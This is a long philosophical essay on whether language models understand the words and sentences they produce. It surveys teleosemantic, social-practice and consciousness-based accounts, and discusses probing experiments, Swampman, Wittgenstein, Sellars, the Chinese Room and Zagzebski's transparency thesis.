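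But a system's overall task does not settle what each of its internal states is about. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank that hires a financial adviser to choose loans that will improve its finances. He does well, and the bank asks what he looks for in an application. If he replies that he looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances, he is holding something back, because he must be looking for some other property. The bank's goal is his reason for looking for that property. Similarly, predicting text could be the reason a model has states about the world.

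Williams describes how a model asked to continue a text written by someone who is bad at geography could first represent the true capital and then adjust its answer towards the mistake that person would probably make. Goldstein and Levinstein give a real example, in which researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board to it. Probes could still classify each of the sixty-four squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. This makes it plausible that training on sequences can produce internal states about what lies behind them, although a successful probe does not by itself show that the model uses the information.

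### What human feedback adds

Many models go through a further stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers may ask them to judge how helpful, honest and harmless the answers are. Developers then train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model's scores guide further changes to the language model's weights.

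Williams argues that training on raters' judgments changes the model's task. A false answer that resembles ordinary writing can do well in next-word training, but raters may reject it because it is false. Truth then helps to explain why the model answers as it does, so producing true and appropriate answers becomes part of its task. Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion. They also compare a model to people who have never been near enriched uranium but can think and talk about it because others have told them about it. Training text might connect a model to the world in the same way. Williams is more cautious about that connection because people often write about things that are absent, fictional or false.

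However, raters can only reward what they believe to be true. If most of them thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, the training would favour "Sydney". One could conclude that the model's real function is to please raters. A defender of worldly content can reply that the frog's case is just as indirect, since food mattered to evolution only through its effect on survival and reproduction. Truth explains raters' approval in much the same way if they usually check the facts, but not if they mostly reward confident prose. Knowing that a model received human feedback is therefore not enough to determine the function of its answers.

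What a program's outputs mean may also depend on which feedback it learns from. Cappelen and Dever describe a loan program that first learns from whether borrowers defaulted, so its "yes" means that a loan is safe from default. The programmer then retrains it on how much money each decision cost the bank. The program now makes more errors about which borrowers will default, but fewer expensive ones. Cappelen and Dever suggest that "yes" may now mean that a loan is safe from *costly* default, in which case the program has not become less accurate. Fine-tuning could change what a language model's words mean in the same way.

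### Looking for worldly content inside a model

Even if a model has the task of giving true answers, its internal states might track only patterns among words rather than the world. It is hard to tell which they track because patterns among words often resemble patterns in the world. Words for similar colours appear in similar contexts, so a model that has learned only how people use colour words will have states that partly match the similarities between the colours themselves.

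Williams asks whether the model's processing depends on the relations among its internal states, and whether the match with the world explains why the model succeeds. An experiment by Jack Merullo and colleagues bears on the first question. They found that when a model answers "Warsaw" to a question about Poland's capital, it adds a particular list of numbers to its activations. Adding the same list while the model was processing other countries pushed it towards "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but where it worked, the same operation applied to many pairs of countries and capitals.

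To answer the question about success, Williams proposes changing a model's activations to match either the facts or the patterns of word use more closely. Australia's capital would be a good test, since "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". If matching the facts improves performance more, the model relies on a correspondence with the world. Performance has to mean producing probable words if the model was trained only on prediction, and producing true answers if it has learned from suitable feedback.

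Yida Chen and colleagues have run part of this test. They found activations corresponding to cities' latitude and longitude, then moved them away from the correct values. The models became significantly worse at naming a city's country. Williams points out that these models had learned only to predict words, so the researchers should have measured success by probability rather than truth. The researchers also did not alter the patterns of word use for comparison. The result suggests that the models use information about places, but does not yet rule out the textual explanation.

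### Turning a name and a predicate into a claim

A user of compositional symbols also has to combine their contents. Wright complained that no state of Evans's speaker corresponded to the rule for combining words. Cappelen and Dever approach a related problem by imagining SmartCredit, a neural network that assesses borrowers and outputs "Lucie is high risk". Even if one part of this output refers to Lucie and another to the property of being high risk, the system might only be listing a person and a property. Cappelen and Dever ask what makes it predicate the property of her.

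Cappelen and Dever start from a theory on which predication is an act. According to the philosopher Peter Hanks, to predicate greenness of something is to sort it with other green things, whether in speech, in thought or by moving it. Hanks even applies this to wasps trained with sugar to fly towards the smell of TNT. Cappelen and Dever then consider the hypothesis that an act counts as predication because its function is to produce judgements that guide action. If SmartCredit's way of combining "Lucie" with "high risk" has that function, the combination is a claim about Lucie, even if SmartCredit cannot say what predication is.

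They explore this hypothesis without endorsing it, and leave open where the function comes from. It could come from the designers' intentions, from whatever counts as survival for an AI system, or from the goals of the people and the system taken together. The choice matters when, for example, a bank intends SmartCredit to identify risky borrowers but keeps using it because the managers like its verdicts.

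The hypothesis is easier to apply to SmartCredit than to a language model. Next-word training favours states that take account of how words combine. Text about cats running up trees is more likely after "dogs chase cats" than after "cats chase dogs", so a model predicts better if its states reflect which animal does the chasing. But predicting the next word is not obviously making a judgement that guides action. The case is stronger for a model whose outputs operate other software, and Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a later blog post that models are increasingly part of such systems. Even in people, not every claim guides action, since someone can imagine that Lucie is high risk without believing it. A historical theorist would have to trace the function to the many other occasions when combining words this way did lead to belief.

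### Swampman and copied weights

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning destroying him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into his exact physical duplicate. The duplicate, Swampman, goes home and talks to Davidson's friends, who notice no difference. Davidson did not think Swampman meant anything by its sounds, since it had never learned a word. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, and the case has become a standard objection to historical theories. Swampman distinguishes "dogs chase cats" from "cats chase dogs" as reliably as Davidson did, and through the same causal structure.

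Copying the weights of a language model looks like a realistic version of the story, since the copy can run on a new machine that has never processed any training text. But the copy's weights have their values because training gave those values to the original. For Millikan, a thing can get its proper function from what it is a copy of, as a newborn's heart does. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) describes historical functions as deriving from the past of "a system or lineage of systems", and a copied model clearly belongs to a lineage.

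Dretske's requirement that the learning be the symbol user's own is harder for language models to meet, because companies run many copies of a trained model at once. If each copy is a separate system, it resembles the moth, whose reflex came from events before it was born. Only the trained original would then have contents, and most of the language models people use would lack them. It seems more reasonable to say that the learner is the model all the copies share, or to give up the requirement.

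A true counterpart of Swampman would be a randomly generated file of weights that happened to match a trained model exactly. For a fairly small model, with a billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is one in 2<sup>16,000,000,000</sup>. Such a file is still possible, and no examination of it could distinguish it from a copy of the trained model. On the historical view, only the copy's states would be about something.

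One reply is to accept that Swampman has no thoughts because it lacks the right history. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, because a genuine note has to come from the right place. David Papineau has argued that a theory of representation should explain what representation is in the actual world, as chemistry explains what water is, and need not agree with our intuitions about imaginary cases. Yet we could explain why Swampman fetches an umbrella just as we would for anyone else, by saying that it thinks it is raining. If it has no such thought, something else must explain the behaviour equally well, and it becomes unclear what the history adds to the explanation.

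According to Landau and Keren, Shea holds that Swampman lacks settled contents at first but acquires them as it interacts with its surroundings and learns from success and failure. Shared causes would make this faster, because once its state for "dog" had helped it in a few encounters with dogs, that state could contribute a content to sentences it had never used. A duplicate with a separate entry for each sentence would have to acquire its contents one sentence at a time. It is harder to apply Shea's answer to the random file, because a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Its owners might keep it because its answers were useful, which would at least resemble Shea's process of contributing to a system's survival, but nobody can say how many useful answers would be enough to give it settled contents.

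History can also be given a smaller role. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that an AI system has the function for which people design, deploy or use it, whatever its training rewarded. Its parts then have the functions by which they contribute to that purpose, even if nobody knows about them. The ancient Romans wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and theirs lasted because certain minerals in it formed plates that resisted fractures. The paper holds that forming such plates was the minerals' function, although no Roman could have conceived of them. On this view, the random file's states acquire contents as soon as somebody deploys it to answer questions. The view also allows parts to malfunction and misrepresent, and the contents it assigns bear on how a model does its present job, which is what researchers usually want to know.

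This appeal to other people's intentions works better for machines than for people. Nobody deployed Swampman, so no deployer's intentions could give his thoughts content. If human thoughts got their contents from other people's intentions, we would have to explain what gave those intentions their contents. The same file could also mean different things depending on which company deployed it. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, records a related exchange about whether Swampman's thoughts could have meaning because they are *now* well suited to matching the world. One participant objects that such a theory no longer makes the past part of what meaning is. That seems correct, but it is a reason to rename the theory rather than reject it.

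### Same structure, different past

On these theories, unlike those of Evans and Davies, the same answer can be a mistake from one model and correct from its duplicate. For a less fanciful pair of duplicates, suppose that two copies of a model have been trained only to predict the next word, and one is then trained on human feedback. The raters already like its answers so much that this training changes none of its weights, so the copies remain identical. But truth has helped to preserve that copy's answers, because the raters would have rejected false ones. If that counts as stabilising the answers, then after Poland moves its capital, "Warsaw" is a mistake from that copy but a correct prediction from the other.

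Evans and Davies treat a system's past as evidence about the causes now operating in it. Each of their tests, such as teaching a new name or correcting an old one, would give the same result for both copies, so the copies have the same tacit knowledge, if any. A historical theorist can agree that the copies combine symbols by the same mechanism but hold that they differ in what their symbols are about, and therefore in what they understand.

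The two sides are closer than this suggests. Davies's condition of semantic description leaves open what makes a system's inputs and outputs represent something, and history could be part of the answer. Evans himself held, in work on names that Cappelen and Dever use, that a speaker's information is about whoever is its dominant source. A duplicate made a moment ago has received no information from John, so Evans might have denied that its "a" refers to John. But he could still have said that the duplicate had the same capacity as any other speaker to combine "a" with "bald" and "happy". The two sides still disagree about whether that capacity is already understanding, or becomes understanding only when the words have a history that connects them to something.

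## Understanding as training in a shared practice

Some philosophers argue that a learner comes to understand symbols when other people train her in a practice that has standards of correctness. They point out that a child cannot find out on her own whether she has used "bald" correctly, the way a jay can find out that monarchs are poisonous, because correct use depends partly on what other people call bald. On this view, the learner need not be able to state the standards, but others must be able to hold her to them.

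This view owes most to Ludwig Wittgenstein. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines a customer who hands a shopkeeper a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer marked "apples", finds "red" on a colour chart, and takes out one matching apple for each number as he counts to five. He does something different with each word, so he could presumably also fill an order for "three green apples". When Wittgenstein raises the question of how the shopkeeper knows where to look up "red" or what to do with "five", he answers only that the man acts in this way, and that explanations come to an end somewhere.

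### An ability and not an experience

In another of Wittgenstein's examples, someone writes the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19 and 29, and an onlooker suddenly says that he can go on. Perhaps the formula *n*² + *n* − 1 occurred to him, or he noticed that the differences were 4, 6, 8 and 10, or he just felt that the series was easy. None of these events is the same as understanding the series, since the formula could also occur to someone who had no idea how to use it. The onlooker might also write 41 and carry on without any special experience. Wittgenstein therefore compares understanding to an ability. A feeling of understanding may prompt the onlooker to say he can go on, but if he then can't, he was wrong.

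Wittgenstein also refuses to identify understanding with a mechanism in the brain, so he doesn't support Evans's view. We say that the onlooker understands because of what he does and the circumstances, such as his having learned algebra, without knowing anything about his neurons. That seems to describe accurately how people use the word. But it doesn't show that the mechanism is irrelevant, and Block's lookup table remains a problem for anyone who judges understanding by performance alone.

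### Following a rule

A visitor to London who drifts to the left side of the road conforms to a traffic rule without following it, whereas a local driver follows the rule, though she may never think about it. The difference is surprisingly hard to explain.

Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to write a series by adding two. His teacher has checked his work up to 1000, but after that he writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote earlier fits the rule "add two", but it also fits "add two up to 1000 and four after that". The teacher can explain what she meant, but he may interpret her explanation in an unexpected way too, and so with any further explanation. If following a rule always meant interpreting it first, nobody could follow one. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation,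 and that we see it in what people actually call obeying the rule and going against it.

Examining the pupil's brain does not obviously help. A neuroscientist might find the state that makes him write 1004. But if a classmate who understands the rule writes 1004 because she is tired, a brain state explains that too, and neither state by itself shows that 1004 is a mistake. Saul Kripke took Wittgenstein to mean that no fact about a person considered alone settles what she ought to write next, and that only a community's agreement can. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) applies this to machines, arguing that a machine can print sequences that match addition without following the rule, because following a rule requires a place in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does.

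Kripke's reading is controversial. A woman stranded on an island can miscount her tins of food and notice the error the next day, with nobody there to agree or disagree. But she learned to count from other people, so the case is better evidence that she doesn't need them present than that she never needed their training.

### Sellars on patterns and trainers

In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars considers a related problem for the seemingly plausible view that learning a first language is learning to obey the rules for using its expressions. To obey a rule, and not just conform to it, a learner has to understand it. A rule about when to say "red" is a sentence about the word "red", so she would already need a language in which to understand it. To learn that language by obeying its rules, she would need yet another language in which to understand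 them, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin.

Sellars's solution is a middle case between obeying a rule and merely happening to conform to it. He calls behaviour pattern-governed if it occurs because it fits a pattern, even though the individual does not intend it to. For example, a bee has no conception of its dance, but it moves as it does because natural selection favoured bees whose movements formed that pattern.

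Training can shape children's speech much as natural selection shaped the behavior of bees. In *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974), Sellars describes how trainers might reason. Children ought to say "This is red" in response to red things, so we ought to do whatever is likely to bring that about. Parents therefore encourage the responses that fit and discourage the rest. Similarly, a clock ought to strike on the hour, and the duty to make it do so falls on its maker. A rule about how children ought to speak requires their parents to act, and it helps to explain a child's speech although she has never thought of the rule.

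Sellars holds that every language needs three types of pattern-governed behaviour. Speakers respond to things with words, as when a child sees a red ball and says "This is red". They move from some words to others by inference, and from words to actions, as when someone says "I will now raise my hand" and raises it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, he counts the step from "It is raining" to "The street will be wet" as an inference that needs no hidden premise, and thinks that a word gets its core meaning from steps like this. Much of the training teaches speakers what not to say. If Tom is seriously disposed to say "It is raining and it is not raining", then when he makes the sounds "It is not raining", he is not yet *saying* that it is not raining.

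Sellars also has an account of new combinations. A speaker who says "Fa" uses only part of what "F" and "a" can do in the language, just as a player who puts a pawn on a certain square uses only part of what a pawn can do in chess. Someone who has learned what each word does elsewhere therefore needs no separate training in "Fa". The patterns she acquires include what Wittgenstein called knowing how to go on, as well as the recursive patterns that let sentences grow without limit. Evans would add that a single state for "a" underlies all its uses. Sellars's account is compatible with this but doesn't require it.

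### Criticising one's own usage

For Sellars, a young child's words can have meaning even though she cannot think about how they work. She becomes a full member of the linguistic community only later, when she can think about words as well as things, and can train and criticise other speakers and herself. On his account, children start learning to talk about words while they are still learning to talk about things. Talk about words also begins as pattern-governed behaviour. A child learns to recognise someone's utterance as "2 + 2 = 4" much as she learns to recognise a table.

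Criticising a usage is easier than stating the rule it breaks. The speaker who rejects "the librarian's easiness to please" would correct a child who said it, although she cannot explain what is wrong with it. Sellars writes that trainers know the rules of the language. His account is more believable if trainers only have to recognise particular utterances as right or wrong and respond accordingly, since few parents could state the rules.

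If every speaker needed a teacher who already knew the rules, there could have been no first speaker. The example of the bees suggests that natural selection and people's reactions to one another could have established simple patterns before anyone was able to think about them. If so, symbols can have meaning without training by someone who knows the rules, however important that training is for children today.

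Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains what the rule-governed moves and transitions are. He does not object to the social approach itself, and he criticises Donald Davidson for assuming that languages are not essentially shared. His objection makes the account hard to apply to a machine, because a researcher can record which sentences a language model tends to produce after which others, but Sellars gives her no clear way to tell which of these regularities are moves in a language.

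### Six traits of symbol use

In *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind (2021) start from the idea that a symbol means something only to someone, and only by agreement. They therefore try to describe what taking part in a convention looks like in a system's behaviour, rather than its internal mechanism. They describe human symbol use as having six traits.

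| Trait | What it involves | Does it demand reflection? |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive | Picking up existing and new conventions, such as a new verb from its definition | No |
| Constructive | Introducing conventions, such as a term for a situation that keeps recurring | Not necessarily |
| Embedded | Using each symbol in a way that reflects its relations to the others | No |
| Malleable | Changing what a symbol means to suit the context or a purpose | Partly, since redefining a word on purpose requires seeing that its meaning could be different |
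| Meaningful | Letting meaning guide one's reasoning, and explaining how the meaning justifies the steps | Yes |
| Graded | Having the other traits to a greater or lesser degree | No |

To use symbols meaningfully, a user should find a proof by thinking about what the symbols mean, understand its own reasoning as meaningful, and be able to communicate, for example, why a certain technique helps. Santoro and colleagues mention AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. It uses what it has learned about good positions to narrow its search, but engineers wrote the search procedure by hand, so it cannot explain or refine its reasoning in these terms. This trait requires users to report how they reason, and presumably to do so accurately. Many fluent speakers would do badly if asked to do this for grammar. But the traits come in degrees, so lacking this one makes a user less fluent without disqualifying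 it.

Perfect systematicity isn't required either. Santoro and colleagues cite evidence that adults get only 70–90% of new combinations right, even in fairly simple domains. They add that any mechanism essential to symbol use should show up in what a system can do. Block's machine is a counterexample in principle, since it could behave as if it had all six traits.

In 2021, they thought language models were mostly receptive, and found little evidence that the models understood their own reasoning. Models now routinely explain and revise their answers, so they would do better on at least the behavioural part of the test.

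### Whether people train language models into the practice

Santoro and colleagues think that machines could learn to use symbols fluently by being immersed in human social life. They point to a virtual playroom in which one player sets a task, such as taking a blue duck to the bedroom, and another carries it out. Artificial agents learned to play by imitating people in more than 600,000 recorded episodes. The group proposes combining large records of human behaviour with live feedback from people, from which machines can learn things that nobody knows how to program.

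Sellars's description of training fits part of what happens to a language model. People rarely write "It is raining and it is not raining", so next-word training teaches the model to avoid it too. But the people who wrote the text were not trying to train a model, and it also learns their common mistakes, so next-word training is closer to the evolution of the bee's dance than to a parent's teaching.

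Human feedback is closer to teaching, because raters prefer the answers they think a model ought to give. Sellars attributes nearly the same reasoning to trainers. Teleosemantic accounts focus on what the feedback makes a model's states represent, whereas his focuses on whether people who know the standards shaped the model's behaviour to fit them, which to a large extent they did. A model that handles only text lacks Sellars's transitions from things to words and from words to actions, but one that processes images and operates other software has something like both.

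Even a model's criticism of its own answers might count as taking part in the shared practice. The model has learned from many texts in which people correct each other, and perhaps from raters who reward admissions of error. Anyone who objects that it is only reproducing another pattern would need to identify some further difference between the model and a child, because on Sellars's account children also acquire their first criticisms as patterns.

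### The argument that readers supply the norms

Fenoglio thinks the difference is that people hold one another to account. He relies on Robert Brandom, who compares conversation to a game in which the players keep score. If a colleague tells you that the librarian owns a dog, you can hold her to the claim that the librarian owns an animal, and you can ask how she knows. If she turns out to be wrong, she has to take back her claim. She keeps track of your claims in the same way.

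Fenoglio argues that conversation with a language model is asymmetric communication. Only people decide whether an output is correct and answer for the consequences of acting on it. It is still communication, because the reader interprets the model's sentences and uses them in further exchanges, but the reader provides all the rules. An output has no standing until somebody takes it up, so messages between two models that nobody ever reads or acts on have no standing. Fenoglio holds that greater capability would not change this asymmetry and only makes it easier to forget.

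He thinks human feedback trains the model on some of people's judgements but does not make the model a judge. This points to a gap in the case for community training. A child who has learned a word from her parents may later argue with them about its use and sometimes win, whereas nobody is obliged to answer a model that produces the same argument.

Fenoglio also claims that a model cannot have taken in the reasons behind the raters' preferences because it has nowhere inside it to hold reasons. This is hard to reconcile with his view that standing in a practice is a position and not a capability, so no behaviour could show that a model has it. If that view is right, what is inside the model should not matter either. Researchers can also investigate whether a model's internal states respond to the considerations that moved the raters.

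Nobody trained Swampman, the accidental duplicate of Davidson in his thought experiment, so its first words are not pattern-governed in Sellars's sense. Yet if it promised to return a book, Davidson's friends could hold it to that promise the same afternoon. A language model has had enormous amounts of training, but nobody can hold it to anything. The model therefore has the better claim to understand if training by people who know the standards is enough, but Swampman does if understanding depends on being answerable to others.

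Small children make it hard to accept answerability as a condition for understanding. A two-year-old seems to understand "the dog is chasing the cat" when she points to the right picture, even though adults decide whether her own words are correct and answer for what happens if someone acts on them. Fenoglio could reply that adults are already bringing her into the practice and will hold her to account when she is older. But a child with a severe disability may never reach that point, and she can still understand the sentence. Fenoglio's argument gives good grounds for holding people responsible for what they do with a model's output, but we need a separate argument to show that a user who cannot bear responsibility cannot understand. He also leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a standing of their own.

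## Understanding as awareness

Even if a speaker's words have shared internal causes, a suitable history and the approval of everyone who taught her, we can still ask whether they mean anything *to her*. Philosophers who think understanding depends on the answer disagree about what it takes for words to mean something to a speaker. Some say she must consciously experience what the words mean, and others say she must be able to tell whether she understands them. A weaker requirement is that she can use what she knows about the words in her reasoning, even if she cannot state it.

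### The Chinese Room

The most famous argument that understanding requires experience began as a reply to claims about computer programs. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives badly burned, and he storms out without paying. When people are asked whether he ate the hamburger, they say no, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

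Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines running a computer program by hand. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese characters, with rules in English for matching characters by their shapes. Unknown to him, the batches are background information, a story and some questions, and the characters he passes back are answers. Eventually nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands only the English ones. Because he can run the program without understanding Chinese, he concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

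The paper is mainly about intentionality, the property mental states have of being about something. Searle only later argued in detail that intentionality depends on consciousness, but his evidence in 1980 already came from the point of view of the person in the room. He says we can test a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if our own minds worked that way, and he finds it "quite obvious" that he does not understand the Chinese.

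Suppose the program can handle any question, and somebody outside asks in Chinese, "Do you understand Chinese?" A native speaker would say yes, so the room will too. If the same person asks the man in English, he will say no. Searle's argument relies on believing the man's English answer and applying it to the whole room.

The man's behaviour confirms his report that he doesn't understand Chinese. He cannot tell anyone what the Chinese story is about, and a note in Chinese warning him that the building was on fire would not make him leave. But this evidence confirms only that *he* doesn't understand.

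### The systems reply

Searle's critics at Berkeley said that the whole system understood Chinese, and that the man was only one part of it. The other parts were the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of characters. Searle replied that the man could memorise all of it, leave the room and do the work in his head, so that the system became a part of him. Searle thought that the man still would not understand Chinese, and therefore that no part of him could.

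If the man in Searle's Chinese room memorised the rules, his ignorance of Chinese would still be compatible with a process in him understanding it. Suppose he had instead memorised a chess program, written as rules for rearranging numbers. He might beat a grandmaster without knowing that he was playing a game. He could not say whether his bishop was well placed, even though something in the process he was carrying out would be evaluating its position.

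Searle considers the suggestion that the man now contains one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He answers that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But this describes what the man knows about the characters, and the dispute is over whether the Chinese subsystem knows more. Searle accuses his critics of begging the question by insisting that the system must understand, and he is right that passing for a native speaker doesn't prove that it does. His own answer also begs the question, though, and it is he, rather than his critics, who needs a clear case in which a program runs and nothing understands.

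Searle also objects that the systems reply would make stomachs understand, since we can describe digestion as information processing. The accounts based on shared causes and history could exclude stomachs, which presumably have neither states that each contribute the same meaning to many outputs nor states that persist because they carried information about something. But anyone who gives this answer has accepted part of his conclusion, because having the right history is more than running the right program.

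Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that the Chinese Room is persuasive because it relies on a picture of computers that was accurate in 1980. In that picture, programmers write fixed rules for separate symbols, and nothing in the rulebook makes "mountain" more like "river" than like any other word. Neural networks instead learn from data and give related words related activations, so the man with his rulebook is a poor analogy for a language model. But Searle had already considered a program that simulates every synapse of a Chinese speaker's brain, and imagined the man running it by turning valves in a network of water pipes. The man could also do a language model's multiplications by hand without learning any Chinese. Kim accepts that the formal argument may survive, so the criticism is mainly about how far we should trust our intuitions about the case.

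### Understanding without consciousness

*Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) offers a more direct challenge. It rejects the mathematician Roger Penrose's claim that "understanding" normally requires some awareness. The paper argues that Searle confuses handling meaning competently with experiencing it. Meaning, in its view, has a structure of its own, and a system can be sensitive to that structure without being conscious. The paper agrees with Searle that the original room does not understand, but on the grounds that the room's rulebook contains no model of how meanings are related. It argues that language models do have such a model and therefore understand, but it does not claim that they are conscious.

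One example in this argument is the mathematical idea of a group, which goes back to Évariste Galois. Once mathematicians had defined it, groups turned out to have many properties that nobody had thought of, so a meaning can go beyond anyone's awareness of it. However, the example doesn't show that anyone can *understand* without awareness. A theorem about groups followed from the definition before anyone discovered it, but nobody understood it then. The argument therefore depends on whether language models are sensitive to meaning in the right way, which is partly a question for experiments.

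The paper also claims that the mathematics of quantum theory naturally describes how meanings combine. That claim is contested, but the argument about consciousness does not depend on it. The paper holds that meanings combine non-compositionally, so that one cannot in general recover the meaning of the whole from its parts. It is therefore awkward to cite in support of a machine's grasp of compositional symbols.

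Asking what exactly someone is supposed to understand makes it easier to see what experience might add. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), recommend specifying both the system and the target before asking whether one understands the other. They also distinguish what constitutes understanding from what is only evidence for it. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements and is right 83% of the time. The other uses Newton's formula, ignoring air resistance, and is right 76% of the time. Someone who thinks understanding consists in good performance may prefer the table, while someone who thinks performance is only evidence of what is inside the program may prefer the formula, because it represents how distance depends on time.

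Chen and colleagues acknowledge that experience does not help to explain the difference between these programs. It matters more for understanding some other things. They cite the philosopher Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that the girl has not had the experiences that would let her understand love, not that she misuses the word. Even here, Chen and colleagues suggest, the experience may be needed only to build the right internal model, which may then provide the understanding.

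With compositional symbols, we can separate understanding the words from understanding how they combine. Perhaps nobody fully understands "grief" without having grieved. But a child who has never grieved can still tell that "the judge's grief surprised the librarian" and "the librarian's grief surprised the judge" describe different situations. So even if understanding some words requires experience, understanding how words combine may not. A defender of Searle can reply that the child is conscious and experiences the two sentences differently. Most people do, but an experience can accompany understanding without being part of it.

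### Being able to tell that one understands

A person might consciously experience a sentence as meaningful and be wrong about what it means. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski connects understanding with awareness differently. In *Recovering Understanding* (2001), she describes understanding as a grasp of structures such as a car, a piece of music or a person's character. She contrasts it with knowledge in a passage that Grimm quotes in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge* (2006). Knowledge requires truth, which we cannot check by introspection alone, so we may know something without knowing that we know it. But she holds that "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands", a property she calls conscious transparency.

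Sentence structure seems like something a person can grasp in this way. Imagine a woman who hears Hungarian as noise but points to the right picture whenever someone describes it in Hungarian. She thinks she is guessing and is surprised by her score. It would be strange to say that she understands Hungarian. An ordinary listener would not be surprised to have picked the right picture, because she knows what she heard.

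However, the Hungarian case can also be explained by how little the woman can do with what she has picked up. She can use it to choose pictures, but she cannot pass on a message, laugh at a joke or notice that two speakers contradict each other. If she could do these things as well and still insisted that she was guessing, we might start to think that she understood Hungarian and was wrong about herself.

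People certainly sometimes feel that they understand something when they don't. J. D. Trout, in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), argues that scientists and laypeople treat a feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation is good, although the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. He attributes the feeling partly to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the tendency to think after the fact that one could have seen something coming. Words can produce the same false confidence, as when a man reads "inflammable" on a can, takes it to mean that the contents will not burn, and feels sure he understands the label.

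Zagzebski could reply that the man doesn't understand it, so he is not a counterexample. She claims that understanding brings awareness of itself, not that every feeling of understanding is genuine. But the case does count against her further claim that people troubled by sceptical doubts can trust their apparent understanding more than almost any other state. If the man could not tell his misreading from a correct reading, his sense of having understood did not guarantee that he had.

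Children are a better test of whether understanding requires awareness of itself. Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, holds that understanding something means grasping how one thing depends on another, well enough to anticipate what would happen if something changed. A person who understands why a cup spilled can tell that the cause was the nudge to the table, not the music or the time of day. Grimm argues that very young children can make this sort of distinction. Susan Carey and her colleagues showed infants of seven to ten months a beanbag flying out from behind a screen. When the screen was removed, the infants looked longer if nobody was there, as if they had expected a thrower. Alison Gopnik found that children of two or three could work out which blocks made a machine play music.

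Looking times are indirect evidence, so one could doubt that the infants understood anything about throwing. The evidence from the machine is more convincing, because the children had to work out which features of the blocks mattered. Neither group could have reflected on whether they understood. Grimm allows that one might call adult understanding "reflective" and give the childish kind a separate name, but then awareness belongs to only one kind of understanding. A similar case in language is the two-year-old who can point to the picture of the dog chasing the cat but is too young to consider whether she understands.

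Grimm also argues that understanding requires an accurate picture of the world that came from a reliable source, and that one cannot tell by reflection whether one's picture meets either condition. Understanding a word may not require a reliable source. Waights Hickman, in *Practical Knowledge and Linguistic Competence*, describes an example based on Dean Pettit's work, in which someone tries to mislead Anne about a word's meaning but accidentally tells her the truth. Anne still seems to understand the word. But she would not if she had been told something false, and she could not have detected the difference by reflection alone.

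Taken literally, Zagzebski's requirement also seems to lead to a regress. If understanding a sentence requires understanding that one understands it, that second understanding requires a third, and so on. She can avoid this by saying that a single state makes a person aware of both the sentence and her own grasp of it. That plausibly describes a fluent adult, but the case of the two-year-old gives us little reason to think that everyone who understands is in such a state.

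### Speaking for reasons

Michael Dummett, a British philosopher of language, placed awareness closer to what speakers do. He discussed a joke in which a woman, asked whether she speaks Spanish, replies that she doesn't know because she has never tried. Someone who has never swum can sensibly say this about swimming, because he knows what swimming is and can get into the water to find out, but someone who has never learned Spanish doesn't know what to try. Dummett concluded that speaking a language involves knowledge and is not just a trained skill. He called this knowledge implicit because speakers mostly cannot state it. He suggested that a person knows a principle implicitly if she would recognise a correct statement of it when offered one.

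Waights Hickman (2020), in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, develops Dummett's idea that using language is the clearest example of rational activity. She argues that speakers know what words mean and how combining them affects meaning, and that they rely on this knowledge whenever they communicate. They may be unable to state this knowledge and, unlike Dummett, she allows that they might not even recognise an accurate statement of it. But this knowledge differs from tacit knowledge as Evans described it, because it can give speakers reasons for what they do.

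Her argument starts from the fact that people choose their words to achieve something. Suppose a speaker reassures a nervous new colleague by saying that the librarian is easy to please. Her reason for choosing that sentence is what it means. But a fact can be someone's reason only if she knows it. The philosopher John Hyman compares this to following a guide. A traveller who sees his guide turn left and goes after him is following the guide, but one who only hallucinates the turn is not, even if the guide really has turned left. So if the meaning of the sentence is the speaker's reason for saying it, she must know what it means.

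Jennifer Hornsby, a critic of this view, accepts that people have reasons for what they say but denies that they need knowledge of meaning to say it. She holds that speakers voice their thoughts directly and listeners hear the meaning in the words. This fits how conversation feels. Waights Hickman answers that much of the knowledge we act on never comes to mind. Someone walking to the post office will say she is going that way because it leads there, but each step also depends on what she knows about street names and traffic. A speaker's knowledge of meaning may guide her similarly, without her noticing.

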